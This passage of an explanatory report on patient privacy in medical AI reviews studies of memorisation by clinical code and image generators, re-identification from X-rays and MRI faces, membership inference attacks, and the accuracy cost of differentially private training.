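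The published rates could understate the true risk for other reasons. Ronaghi and colleagues took a single output for each prompt, but someone with time could ask for hundreds and compare them. Li and colleagues did not try to attack their models. Neither team measured how turning a model into a chatbot affects memorised notes. That change could make the model less likely to continue a note word for word but more likely to answer a direct question about a patient.

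Ronaghi and colleagues have published their code. A hospital that wants to run the same test on its own model would need a list of the standard phrases in its notes, so that the program can separate them from patients' details.

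## Models trained on coded records and medical images

The coded part of Anna Keller's record contains no sentences, so a model trained on it can't reveal her son's arrest, but it could produce the code for HIV. A chest X-ray could identify Anna even without her name on it, because nobody else has quite the same ribs.

### Six tests on one model

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, which can generate a patient's future codes and can also turn a record into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use to compare patients. The team ran six tests:

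| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the generated codes get closer to the real record as the prompt gets longer? | Yes, but the closest matches were routine blood tests |
| Does the model produce a sensitive diagnosis that the prompt left out? | More often as the prompt gets longer |
| Can a classifier read sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings? | Barely, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Does the model's confidence separate patients in the training data from others? | No significant difference |
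| Does a prediction change when the patient's age changes? | Little between similar ages |
| Are patients with rare codes, or over 85, more exposed? | Two rare codes raised concern but nearly give away the diagnosis themselves; no flags among the over-85s |

For the first test, the team took 3,000 patients from the training data, sampled hundreds of possible futures for each and measured how far these were from the real record. The measure treats two drugs for the same illness as close and adds a penalty for events at the wrong time. The closest matches were short records full of normal blood results, which few patients would consider sensitive. The model produced rare codes less often than they occur in the data.

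The second test comes closest to what an attacker would want. Its AUROCs were:

| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |

Someone who knew only a patient's age would learn almost nothing from this model. The team flagged a patient when more than 30% of the generated futures contained the diagnosis, and with age alone it flagged nobody. With 50 codes, 72% of the flags for mental illness were correct. The published counts of flags match the published percentages only if the counts are of correct flags. On that reading, the team flagged about 280 patients for mental illness, and 202 of them were among the roughly 1,770 patients who had such a diagnosis. For substance abuse, 162 of about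 281 flags were correct.

The model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, although the researchers could see no cue for it. The prediction only just passed the threshold. The diagnosis appeared in 31% of the futures the model generated for that patient, while about 7% of all patients had a substance abuse diagnosis. A model trained without this patient's records might have given a similar figure, but the researchers had no such model for comparison.

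The weak results on embeddings offer little reassurance either. The generated futures show that 50 codes contain enough medical information to beat chance comfortably, so a classifier whose AUROC stays near 0.5 with the same codes has probably failed to use that information. The classifier did reach AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on a toy model in which the team had planted a rule to imitate memorisation.

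Patients over 85 make up about 5% of MIMIC, and being in a small group makes each of them easier to identify. The model flagged none of them, and its AUROCs for them ranged from 0.47 to 0.57. But in the tests that used codes, only about 0.6% of these patients had a substance abuse diagnosis, so there were few such diagnoses for the model to reveal.

### Adding patients the model had never seen

In a November 2026 study, Stibbe and colleagues trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the coded MIMIC-IV records of 228,508 patients and held other patients out of training. They tested the model early in training, when it predicted unseen patients best, and again at the end of a four-day run.

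When the model continued a record from a long prompt of 320 to 400 tokens, it was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Over the 100 tokens it had to fill in, that is less than one extra correct token per patient. Early in training, the gap was close to zero.

The depression test shows most clearly what a comparison group adds. The team used 300 patients in each of four groups and generated 20 futures for each patient. These are the shares of futures that contained a depression diagnosis, at the point where the model predicted best:

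| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Patients without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

In the middle column, the model produced the diagnosis more often for patients who really had it. The right-hand column has the same gap for patients the model had never seen, so the gap reflects medical knowledge, although the middle column alone would suggest a leak. Tonekaboni and colleagues had only the equivalent of the middle column, so their rising AUROCs can't show whether EHRMamba2 memorised anyone.

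The canary test, which used a random A or B marker at the end of each record, found some memorisation. The AUROC for recovering the correct marker was 0.512 early in training and 0.549 at the best point, while for patients outside the training data it stayed at about 0.50. The model gave the correct marker a probability above 55% for 30,529 training patients and the wrong marker a probability above 55% for 22,311. It gave the correct marker a probability above 75% for only one patient, and the wrong marker for one other.

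The model that Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients assigned a probability above 75% to the correct marker for 979 of them, so their test could detect memorisation. The full model's AUROC of 0.549 therefore suggests that it retained very little about individuals. EHRMamba2's weak results do not support the same conclusion. Stibbe and colleagues' full model did learn useful patterns from the records, averaging an AUROC of 0.82 on five forecasting tasks, such as predicting death in hospital.

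Their study has its own gaps. The markers were in a separately trained copy of the model, and the depression test had no overfitted model for comparison. About a third of the patients with depression were first diagnosed more than 1,000 tokens into the record, a point the generated futures may not have reached.

### Image generators that copy scans

Hospitals that can't share real scans hope to share artificial ones instead. Many programs that make these are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a real scan in small steps, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new scan, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computing. If the training set is small, the network can do well in training by turning any noisy image back into the nearest training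 scan.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, measured how often this happens. The study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2025. They trained seven such models on four kinds of scan and had each generate as many images as it had trained on. They then used a second network to detect copies, including flipped, rotated or slightly brightened ones. On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the generated scans were copies. The figures below are for models built with MONAI, a widely used toolkit. The last column shows the effect of randomly flipping and slightly rotating the scans during training.

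| Scans | Number in training | Training scans memorised | Generated scans that were copies | Memorised with flips and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT (small 3D pieces) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 36.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 27.1% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% |

These are shares of scans, which can differ from shares of patients. The 242 heart pieces, for example, came from only 51 people. In a test on chest X-rays that the generator was not trained on, the detector still marked 5.9% as memorised. The true figure for chest X-rays is therefore probably nearer 27% than 33%, and the 5.6% after flips and rotations is no higher than this error rate.

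Two experts compared a sample of the detected copies with the originals. Each judged that 6 of the 50 chest X-rays weren't copies. One expert called 6 of the X-rays exact copies and the other called 13. The rest lacked small details such as fine blood vessels. Of the 25 heart scans, one expert called 16 exact and the other 22. A near-copy exposes someone only if it still contains enough of their anatomy for a match, which the experts didn't test.

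Training on more chest X-rays lowered the share of scans the model memorised but raised the number, from about 2,700 of 5,000 to about 3,500 of 20,000. A hospital that reports a falling percentage may therefore be exposing more people. Longer training also increased memorisation. The X-ray generator's quality score stopped improving after about 33,000 training steps, but the number of memorised images kept rising in a run of 200,000 steps.

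Dar and colleagues conclude that diffusion models memorise more than other kinds of generator, but their figures are less clear. One rival, which combines an autoencoder (a network that compresses images) with a transformer, memorised 58.3% of the knee scans and 40.2% of the brain scans, more than either diffusion model. Its images were worse overall, though, and a blurry copy is harder to recognise. An earlier study, *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (2023), found that 59% of a small set of heart scans were memorised, but it generated four times as many images as the training set held, and generating more images turns up more copies.

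### Newer generators and their detectors

Later generators produce a chest X-ray from a written description. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) compared 11 of them, nine of which they had fine-tuned on 237,388 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their reports. They gave each model the descriptions of 2,000 training images and generated ten versions of each image. A network then estimated the probability that each generated X-ray showed the same patient as the original. Depending on the generator, between 10% and 25% of the training images had at least one version with an estimated probability above 0.85.

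That range is hard to interpret. Real pairs of X-rays from the same patient averaged only 0.59, so the network often misses true matches in this collection. Dutt and colleagues give no score for pairs from different patients, which would show how often the network reports a false match. They also conclude that an average synthetic image carries about the same risk as a real scan, because several generators averaged 0.55 to 0.57. But the generators' scores come from the best of ten tries, while the score for real scans is an average of single pairs.

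Images with signs of disease scored higher than healthy ones, which fits the idea that models memorise rare examples. The three lowest rates, 10% to 12%, came from large generators in which the team had trained only a small set of added parameters. These generators mostly ignored the written description, so their X-rays may simply not have resembled any particular patient's.

De-identification can increase memorisation. In *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025), Dutt found that the prompts most strongly memorised in X-ray generation were those with traces of de-identification, the markers that replace a removed name or date. These markers contributed more to memorisation than any other words in the prompts, and existing remedies applied during image generation didn't reduce it enough.

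Estimates also depend heavily on the detector. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, built a new detector for brain MRI. Its average F1 was 33 percentage points higher than that of existing methods when the images were perfectly aligned, and 46 points higher when they were shifted or distorted, as real outputs often are. Two teams using different detectors could therefore report very different shares of affected patients for the same generator.

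### Matching two X-rays to one person

A copied scan harms a patient only if someone can tell whose it is. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. On 100,000 test pairs, half of which showed the same patient twice, the network reached an AUROC of 0.994 and classified 95.6% correctly. When the two X-rays were taken 12 years apart, it still recognised 86% of the pairs. It relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs.

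As with HIV, the reliability of a match depends on how common true matches are. The network wrongly matched 889 of 50,000 pairs from different people, or 1.8%. If an attacker compared Anna's X-ray with all 112,120 images, the network would flag about 2,000 strangers along with her own three or four. A second network ranked images by similarity, and its top choice was the right patient 99.6% of the time among 25,596 images and 94.4% of the time on X-rays from a different hospital. Rates that high are possible only if nearly every patient searched for had another image in the pool, and an attacker usually wouldn't know whether that was true.

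The attacker also needs an X-ray already labelled with Anna's name, for example from a stolen disc. Packhäuser and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that someone with an unnamed image could still link it to other datasets and gather enough facts to identify the patient.

Brain scans allow the same kind of linking. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, removed the skull and face from MRI scans, aligned the remaining images of the brain and compared them using standard similarity formulas, which needed no training data. They matched scans from the same person with near-perfect accuracy, even between different scanners and in people whose memory was declining. Their largest real test had 227 participants, far fewer than a national archive would hold.

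### Faces in brain scans

An MRI scan of the head includes the skin, so a program can reconstruct the face. This removes an attacker's main obstacle to identifying the patient, because most people's photographs are much easier to get than their X-rays.

Christopher Schwarz's team at the Mayo Clinic used Microsoft's face recognition service to match photographs to the right MRI scan for 70 of 84 volunteers in 2019 and for 97% of 157 volunteers in 2021. Microsoft has since restricted access to the service, so Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) tried free software on 182 participants in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*. The best programs were right 58% to 59% of the time. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans of adults* reports that earlier work found lower match rates for other scans than the Mayo Clinic team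 found for MRI, at 78% to 83% for CT and at most 42% for PET.

Research groups commonly remove the face from a scan before publishing it. In the 2021 study, this cut the match rate to between 3% and 10%, depending on the tool. When the team then filled the gap with an average face, the rate rose to between 28% and 38%, apparently because the software could again use the parts of the real face that were left.

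Each of these tests had a small pool of candidates, all of whom had a scan. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, simulated what happens when the pool grows. They generated artificial people with 1,000 random features each and added enough noise to reproduce the accuracy that Schwarz's team found with 157 volunteers.

| Candidates | Face removed | Removed, then replaced with an average face |
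|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 (Black women aged 25 to 29 in the Pittsburgh area) | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 865,000 (all adults aged 20 to 49 there) | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The simulation assumes that faces vary like random numbers, and it leaves out scans with the face intact, which pose the greatest privacy risk. It also shows that the risk depends heavily on the other details published with a scan. An attacker who knows a volunteer's age, sex and race has far fewer candidates to consider, and an attacker who already suspects the scan is Anna's has only her to check.

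In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate the likelihood of identification from 34 types of brain data. In the first round, the experts gave unprocessed structural scans a median of 5 out of 5. They thought between 38% and 67% of the 34 types could be shared with few restrictions, as long as other safeguards were in place. Their ratings cover brains without visible abnormalities, so a patient with a rare malformation may be much easier to recognise.

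### Why the results differ

The size of a model relative to its training data explains part of the contrast between codes, scans and notes. Dividing the number of parameters by the number of training records gives a rough measure of how much room a model has for each one:

| Model | Parameters per record | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Codes, 228,508 patients (Stibbe and colleagues) | about 220 | Markers recovered slightly above chance |
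| Codes, 1,000 patients (same study, assuming the same model size) | about 50,000 | Markers recovered almost perfectly |
| Chest X-rays, 10,000 images (Dar and colleagues) | about 17,000 | 32.6% of images memorised |
| Knee MRI, 904 scans (Dar and colleagues) | about 210,000 | 48.2% of scans memorised |
| Family-practice notes, 26,948 patients (Ronaghi and colleagues) | about 330,000 | 95.9% of outputs contained copied text, given appointment details |

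The measure is crude, because a 3D scan holds far more information than a list of codes, and the model trained on notes had already learned from other text. It also fails for the Munich models, which had hundreds of thousands of parameters per discharge summary but reproduced few names. Those models took the names as input but never had to output them.

The clearest difference between codes and notes is that notes repeat more, because clinicians paste old paragraphs into new notes but don't paste old codes into new lists. Coding also removes detail. Stibbe and colleagues' model, for example, had a vocabulary of only 4,509 tokens and recorded measurements in ten bands, so Anna's blood sugar becomes a token that a tenth of patients share. A scan keeps nearly all of its detail, and image generators have to reproduce it.

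Longer training increases memorisation within a single study, but it doesn't explain the differences between studies. With 20,000 chest X-rays, Dar and colleagues' model memorised 17.7% after 3,000 passes through the data and 5.7% in a shorter run. The model trained on family-practice notes made only three passes. If each training step used 128 full windows of 2,048 tokens, as the published settings suggest, Stibbe and colleagues' model appears to have made several hundred passes, yet it retained far less.

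What an attacker can extract from a model depends partly on whether its training data contained names. The notes model was trained on text that did, so an appointment reminder was enough to make it reveal diagnoses. MIMIC's codes contain no names, so someone who wanted Anna's HIV status from a model trained on them would first have to type in part of her record. That protects her from most strangers, but less well from an insurer that already holds her claims. Removing the name from a scan helps only until someone finds another image of the same body. Anna's employer is unlikely to have her chest X-ray, but he probably has a photograph of her, which he could try to match to a head scan if her clinic published one with the face intact.

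## Finding out that a person's record was used

A model can reveal something about Anna Keller without producing any text about her. Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model only on its own patients' records. Anyone who works out that Anna's record was in the training data also learns that she has HIV. Researchers use the term "membership inference" for working out whether a record was in the training data.

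Membership inference reveals only whether a record was used in training, whereas extraction recovers what the record contains, such as the line about her son's arrest. Unlike extraction, it also requires the attacker to already have the record or part of it, because the attack involves feeding the record to the model and measuring the response. Ronaghi and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of clinical language models assumed an attacker who already had this information.

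### When membership reveals something

Learning that a person's record was used to train a model matters most when everyone in the training data has something sensitive in common. Epic trained Curiosity on 118 million patients, about a third of the US population, so learning that Anna is one of them would reveal little more than that she has seen a doctor. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts from blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Learning that Anna's record was used to train that model would reveal that she has cancer.

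In the HIV clinic example, an attacker who holds Anna's full clinic note can already read that she has HIV. Finding out that her record was used tells the attacker something new only if the part they hold leaves out the disease. Knolle and colleagues tested a version of this on emergency department records by giving the attacker only basic facts, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack was less successful overall, but it still worked well against some patients.

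### Comparing the loss with and without a record

Training lowers a model's error, or loss, on the records it sees, so a model tends to be more confident about those records than about new ones. The simplest test flags a record as used in training if its loss is below a cut-off. This works badly because some records are easier to predict than others. "Lungs clear, heart regular" would have a low loss in almost any clinical model, while an unusual note might have a high loss even after training.

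*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by estimating what the loss would be if the record had not been in the training data. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and measures each model's loss on the record. The losses form two bell curves, one for each group of models, and the attacker checks which curve fits the real model's loss better.

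Suppose the shadow models trained without Anna's note have an average loss of 2.0 on it, those trained with it average 1.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The real model's loss on the note is 1.6. That value is about 6.5 times as likely under the "with" curve as under the "without" curve, which is evidence that her note was in the data. This comparison is close to the one in Feldman's definition of memorisation, except that the attacker applies it to one finished model.

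Training hundreds of shadow models takes a lot of computation, but some attacks need less. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using a single ready-made model for comparison, and reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals' images.

### Why average accuracy misleads

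Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous, because its results are certain for a few people.

On an image classifier, the simple loss test was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images that it ranked as most likely to have been in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. It was good at recognising images that were not in the training data.

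Researchers therefore set the cut-off so that the test wrongly flags only a small share of non-members, often 0.1% or 1%, and report the share of members it catches. A test with no information would flag members and non-members at the same rate.

Even a good score on this measure may say little about one person. Suppose a test catches 1% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of others, and one person in 1,000 is in the data. Among a million people, 1,000 are members, and the test flags 10 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 others. Only 10 of the 1,009 flags are correct, so a positive result raises the probability of membership from 0.1% to about 1%. The same test gives very different answers for other starting points:

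| Share of people in the training data | Chance that a positive result is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 91% |

Most studies use test sets that are half members, which corresponds to the bottom row. An HIV clinic's patients are a tiny share of a city's population, so a positive result would usually be wrong for a random resident, though less often for someone already suspected of being a patient.

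Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, also found that LiRA works less well when the target model is less overconfident about its training data. They trained 256 shadow models for each setting, mostly on images. When the target model was badly overconfident, LiRA identified 10.3% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%, and adding a pretrained starting model cut it to 0.5%, while the target model's accuracy improved.

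### What tests on clinical models have found

Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, trained BERT, its smaller variant DistilBERT, and GPT-2 on hospital notes, including MIMIC-III. They measured how much more often their tests flagged training passages than unseen ones. The largest gap was about 7 percentage points, for GPT-2, when the attacker could see the model's internal calculations. DistilBERT had the smallest gaps. Averaging over all of a patient's passages widened the gap, and patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses tended to be more exposed. The study did not report results at a low false-positive rate, so it doesn't show whether the tests could confidently pick out any patient.

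*De-identification is not enough* (Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stronger signal. The researchers trained a program to assign diagnosis codes to 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. An attacker who saw only the probabilities the program gave to 50 codes could distinguish members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.79. The test flagged members 47 percentage points more often than non-members.

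The team then had GPT-3.5 write a synthetic version of each real note from a list of its key phrases, and trained the program on those instead. For a set of 4,033 notes, the AUROC for detecting the real notes was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.75 when the program trained on the real notes. The synthetic notes probably gave so little protection because each one followed the content of a single real note.

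These are worst-case figures, because the attack learned to recognise members from the program's responses to notes that the testers already knew were or were not used in training. An outsider would not have that information. The study gives no result at a low false-positive rate. It also did not test a version of the notes with identifiers left in, so it shows that de-identification does not prevent membership inference, but not whether it reduces the risk.

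An earlier study by Vakili and Dalianis did make that comparison and found that the test worked about equally well on real and pseudonymised text. They concluded that membership inference is a poor way to measure the benefit of pseudonymisation. Sarkar and colleagues read the same result as proof that pseudonymisation doesn't protect against the attack. The two readings are compatible, because replacing Anna's name makes a model less likely to reveal it but leaves nearly all of her note unchanged, so the attack can still work.

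Results since 2025 vary widely. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about MIMIC-IV records. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others, and could see the probability of each token. The AUROC was 0.54, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the test identified 1.46% of the training pairs. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference (1.59%), so an attacker wouldn't need the exact text, but would learn very little either way. An attack using shadow models, which the study didn't try, might have done better.

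Other tests on fine-tuned models did better. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a test that concentrates on the tokens that are hardest for a model to predict, and reports an AUROC of about 0.73 for two small models fine-tuned on a medical dataset. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports results that varied widely with the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the simple loss test caught 2.8% of members when a Llama model was trained on one healthcare dataset and 25.6% when the same model was trained on another. The study's own best methods caught 14.0% and 53.8%, respectively.

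### Does it work on large models?

Many researchers have doubted that membership inference works on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to training on huge datasets for only a few passes, and to an unclear boundary between members and non-members. Copied notes would make that boundary unclear in medicine too, since an unseen note may share whole paragraphs with one in the training data.

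Other studies reported AUROCs of about 0.8, but often used documents written after the model's training cut-off as the non-members. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that this invalidates the scores, because newer text differs from older text in ways unrelated to training. For example, if all the non-members were notes from 2026, a test could succeed by detecting mentions of drugs that came onto the market that year.

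Hayes and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning documents to training sets at random. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters on web text. The attacks clearly beat chance, but their AUROC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained for one pass on the amount of text usually recommended for their size. With ten passes, the AUROC reached 0.80 for one model.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how large the effect is and when it occurs. A hospital that trains a model with several passes over a few thousand records is closer to the conditions in which the attacks work. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, also found that attacks on large models can succeed when the tester combines evidence from many documents, and a patient with years of notes supplies many.

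Successful membership inference doesn't mean that an attacker can extract the record. Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 documents that their test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 were. They estimated that making the model reproduce even the easiest of these would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Using the test as an audit

A hospital can use membership inference to check its own model before release, because it knows whose records were in the training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Osler*, describes such a check on two medical decision models trained partly on MIMIC-IV. The membership test had an AUROC less than 0.05 above a control's, and the smaller model reproduced none of 300 notes word for word. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2 and found no significant difference between members and non-members of the training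 set.

Some patients can be easy to detect even when the average across patients is close to chance. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the patients in each of seven medical datasets, including X-rays, heart tracings and emergency department records, and calculated a separate AUROC for each patient. Most patients were close to chance, but a few had scores near 1.0, and the number of these patients grew with model size. In a collection of skin images, no images scored 0.95 or above with the smallest model, while about one in ten did with one of the largest, which was pretrained on other images.

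Patients from small groups were often more exposed. In the emergency department data, records of patients on Medicaid were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1% as in the whole dataset. These scores are based on an attacker who knows how the model's confidence would differ with and without each record in the training data. A real attacker would have only rough estimates of that difference and wouldn't know which patients were most vulnerable.

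A warning sign that takes much less computation is the model's loss on unseen records divided by its loss on training records. Jebreel and colleagues found a strong correlation between this ratio and the success of the attack. It was 10 and 71 for the two models easiest to attack, and below 2 for all the models trained with measures against overfitting. For Llemr, the published losses give a ratio of 1.1, which fits the weak results. For the family-practice model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested, the ratio was about 2.1 after one pass through the notes and 4.0 after three. The ratio is also an average, so a low value can't rule out a few exposed patients.

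A good result also holds only for the tests the hospital tried, and the tests are improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) describes a method that detects over 25% more members than strong earlier ones at low false-positive rates. A bad result is a reason to investigate the model, but it is poor proof that any one person's record was used. When Jebreel and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random choices, the test flagged largely different records each time, although its ranking of records by risk was more stable. A patient who wanted to prove that a company had trained on her notes without permission would face the same problem.

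How a hospital should respond to a bad result depends on whose records are in the training data. If the model was trained on a general population, the result mainly suggests that it may have memorised individual records, and the next step is to test whether they can be extracted. If the model was trained only on an HIV clinic's patients, the fact that someone's record was used is itself private. Sarkar and colleagues advise against publishing models of that kind with full access to their probabilities until there is a better defence.

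## Training methods that limit leakage

A hospital can't easily remove one person's influence from a trained model, so most protections change the training data or the way the model learns from it. Of these, differential privacy has the strongest theory behind it. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a model's behaviour.

### What epsilon promises one patient

Imagine two training runs that are identical except that one includes Anna Keller's records and the other leaves them out. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires every outcome to be almost as likely in one run as in the other:

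Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are the datasets with and without Anna, and S is any set of possible models, such as all those that write "HIV" after her name. The rule also holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, caps the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 1, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely in one run as in the other. At ε = 8, the cap is about 2,981 times. δ is a small allowance for exceeding the cap, and developers usually set it to about one divided by the number of records.

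Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that an HIV clinic trained its model on Anna's records. Studying the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, odds of 1 to 1 become at most 2.7 to 1, or 73%. The same calculation, with δ ignored, gives these ceilings:

| Attacker's starting estimate | Ceiling at ε = 1 | Ceiling at ε = 3 | Ceiling at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.97% |
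| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.0% | 75% |

These limits on an attacker's success apply even to one who knows every other record in the data and can inspect the whole model. Real attackers are much less successful. But at ε = 8 the mathematical guarantee alone gives Anna very little protection, so her privacy depends on attacks staying weak.

Differential privacy also limits only how much a model can memorise from Anna's own records. A model trained with it can still infer her infection from her drug list by generalising from other patients' records.

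### Private training, step by step

Researchers use the term "gradient" for the change in the parameters that would reduce a model's error. Private training alters ordinary training as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of patients and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the program shrinks it to that limit.
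3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise scaled to the limit, and updates the parameters with the result.
4. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and training stops when the total reaches the chosen ε.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise on each parameter is also about 1. Anna's note about the arrest is unusual, so its gradient has a length of 5, and the program divides it by 5 to meet the limit. Only her note pushes the model to link her name with her son's arrest, and that push is now at most 1, so the noise hides it. If 400 patients in the batch each push one parameter by 0.05 towards "metformin" after "type 2 diabetes", the total push is 20, and the noise barely matters.

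Differentially private training adds noise to limit what a model can learn from any one patient's record, so it also hides rare cases. If a hospital has only one patient with Wilson's disease, the model can't reliably learn from his record that copper-coloured rings around the cornea are a sign of the disease.

### Protecting the patient instead of the note

Training software usually clips each training example, such as one note or one X-ray, so the guarantee covers a single note rather than all of Anna's notes together. By the simplest rule, someone with k notes gets a guarantee of only k × ε. Patients in the family-practice data that Ronaghi and colleagues used had 14 notes on average, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per note could weaken to ε = 14 per patient, which caps the ratio at about 1.2 million. More careful calculations give a stronger guarantee, but it is still weaker than the one for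 a single note. Copied text makes this worse. If the line about the arrest appears in five notes, the program clips five pushes in the same direction separately, and they add up.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to protect people who contribute several records. A developer can keep at most k records per person and add enough noise to protect all k. Or the developer can sample people instead of records at each training step, average the gradients from several of each person's records, and clip each average. The researchers tested both methods on Enron emails, where the typical sender had two emails and one had 5,049.

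Differential privacy made the model much worse at predicting text. With at most ten emails per sender, a small GPT-2 model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. The loss might be smaller for larger models, and the experiment did not include medical notes.

Even patient-level protection covers only the patient's own file. If a doctor writes in a man's file that his mother has HIV, that sentence counts as his data, not hers.

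### The cost in accuracy

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*. Models trained with differential privacy generally stayed close to their ordinary accuracy when ε was between 5 and 10, but often lost a lot of accuracy when ε was near 1.

The amount of training data matters a great deal. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), Ziller, Mueller and colleagues trained models from scratch on three image collections. In the table, a perfect score is 100. A score of 0 in the first two rows is no better than guessing, and the scores in the last two rows measure overlap with the correct outline.

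| Task and training data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among 165 findings (1.3 million scans) | 71.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Spot skin lesions that need immediate treatment (10,000 photographs) | 51.7 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| Outline the liver (131 CT scans) | 91.6 | 74.7 | 42.8 |
| Outline liver tumours (same scans) | 28.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In a small dataset, each patient appears in a larger share of the batches, so the program needs more noise to reach the same ε.

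Starting from a pretrained model reduces the accuracy lost to private training. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a model pretrained on MIMIC's chest X-rays and then trained privately on 153,502 X-rays from a German hospital. The AUROC was 0.897 without privacy, 0.874 at ε = 7.9 and 0.831 at ε = 0.29. However, the privacy guarantee covers each image, so it is weaker for a patient as a whole, and patients in the collection had about four images each. It also doesn't cover the Boston patients whose X-rays were used for pretraining.

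Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured what it costs to protect those earlier patients too. They trained classifiers on five collections of chest X-rays, again protecting each image, and averaged the AUROCs:

| Starting point | No privacy | ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 |
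| Everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Chest X-rays, private pretraining (ε = 7.9) | 0.844 | 0.772 |

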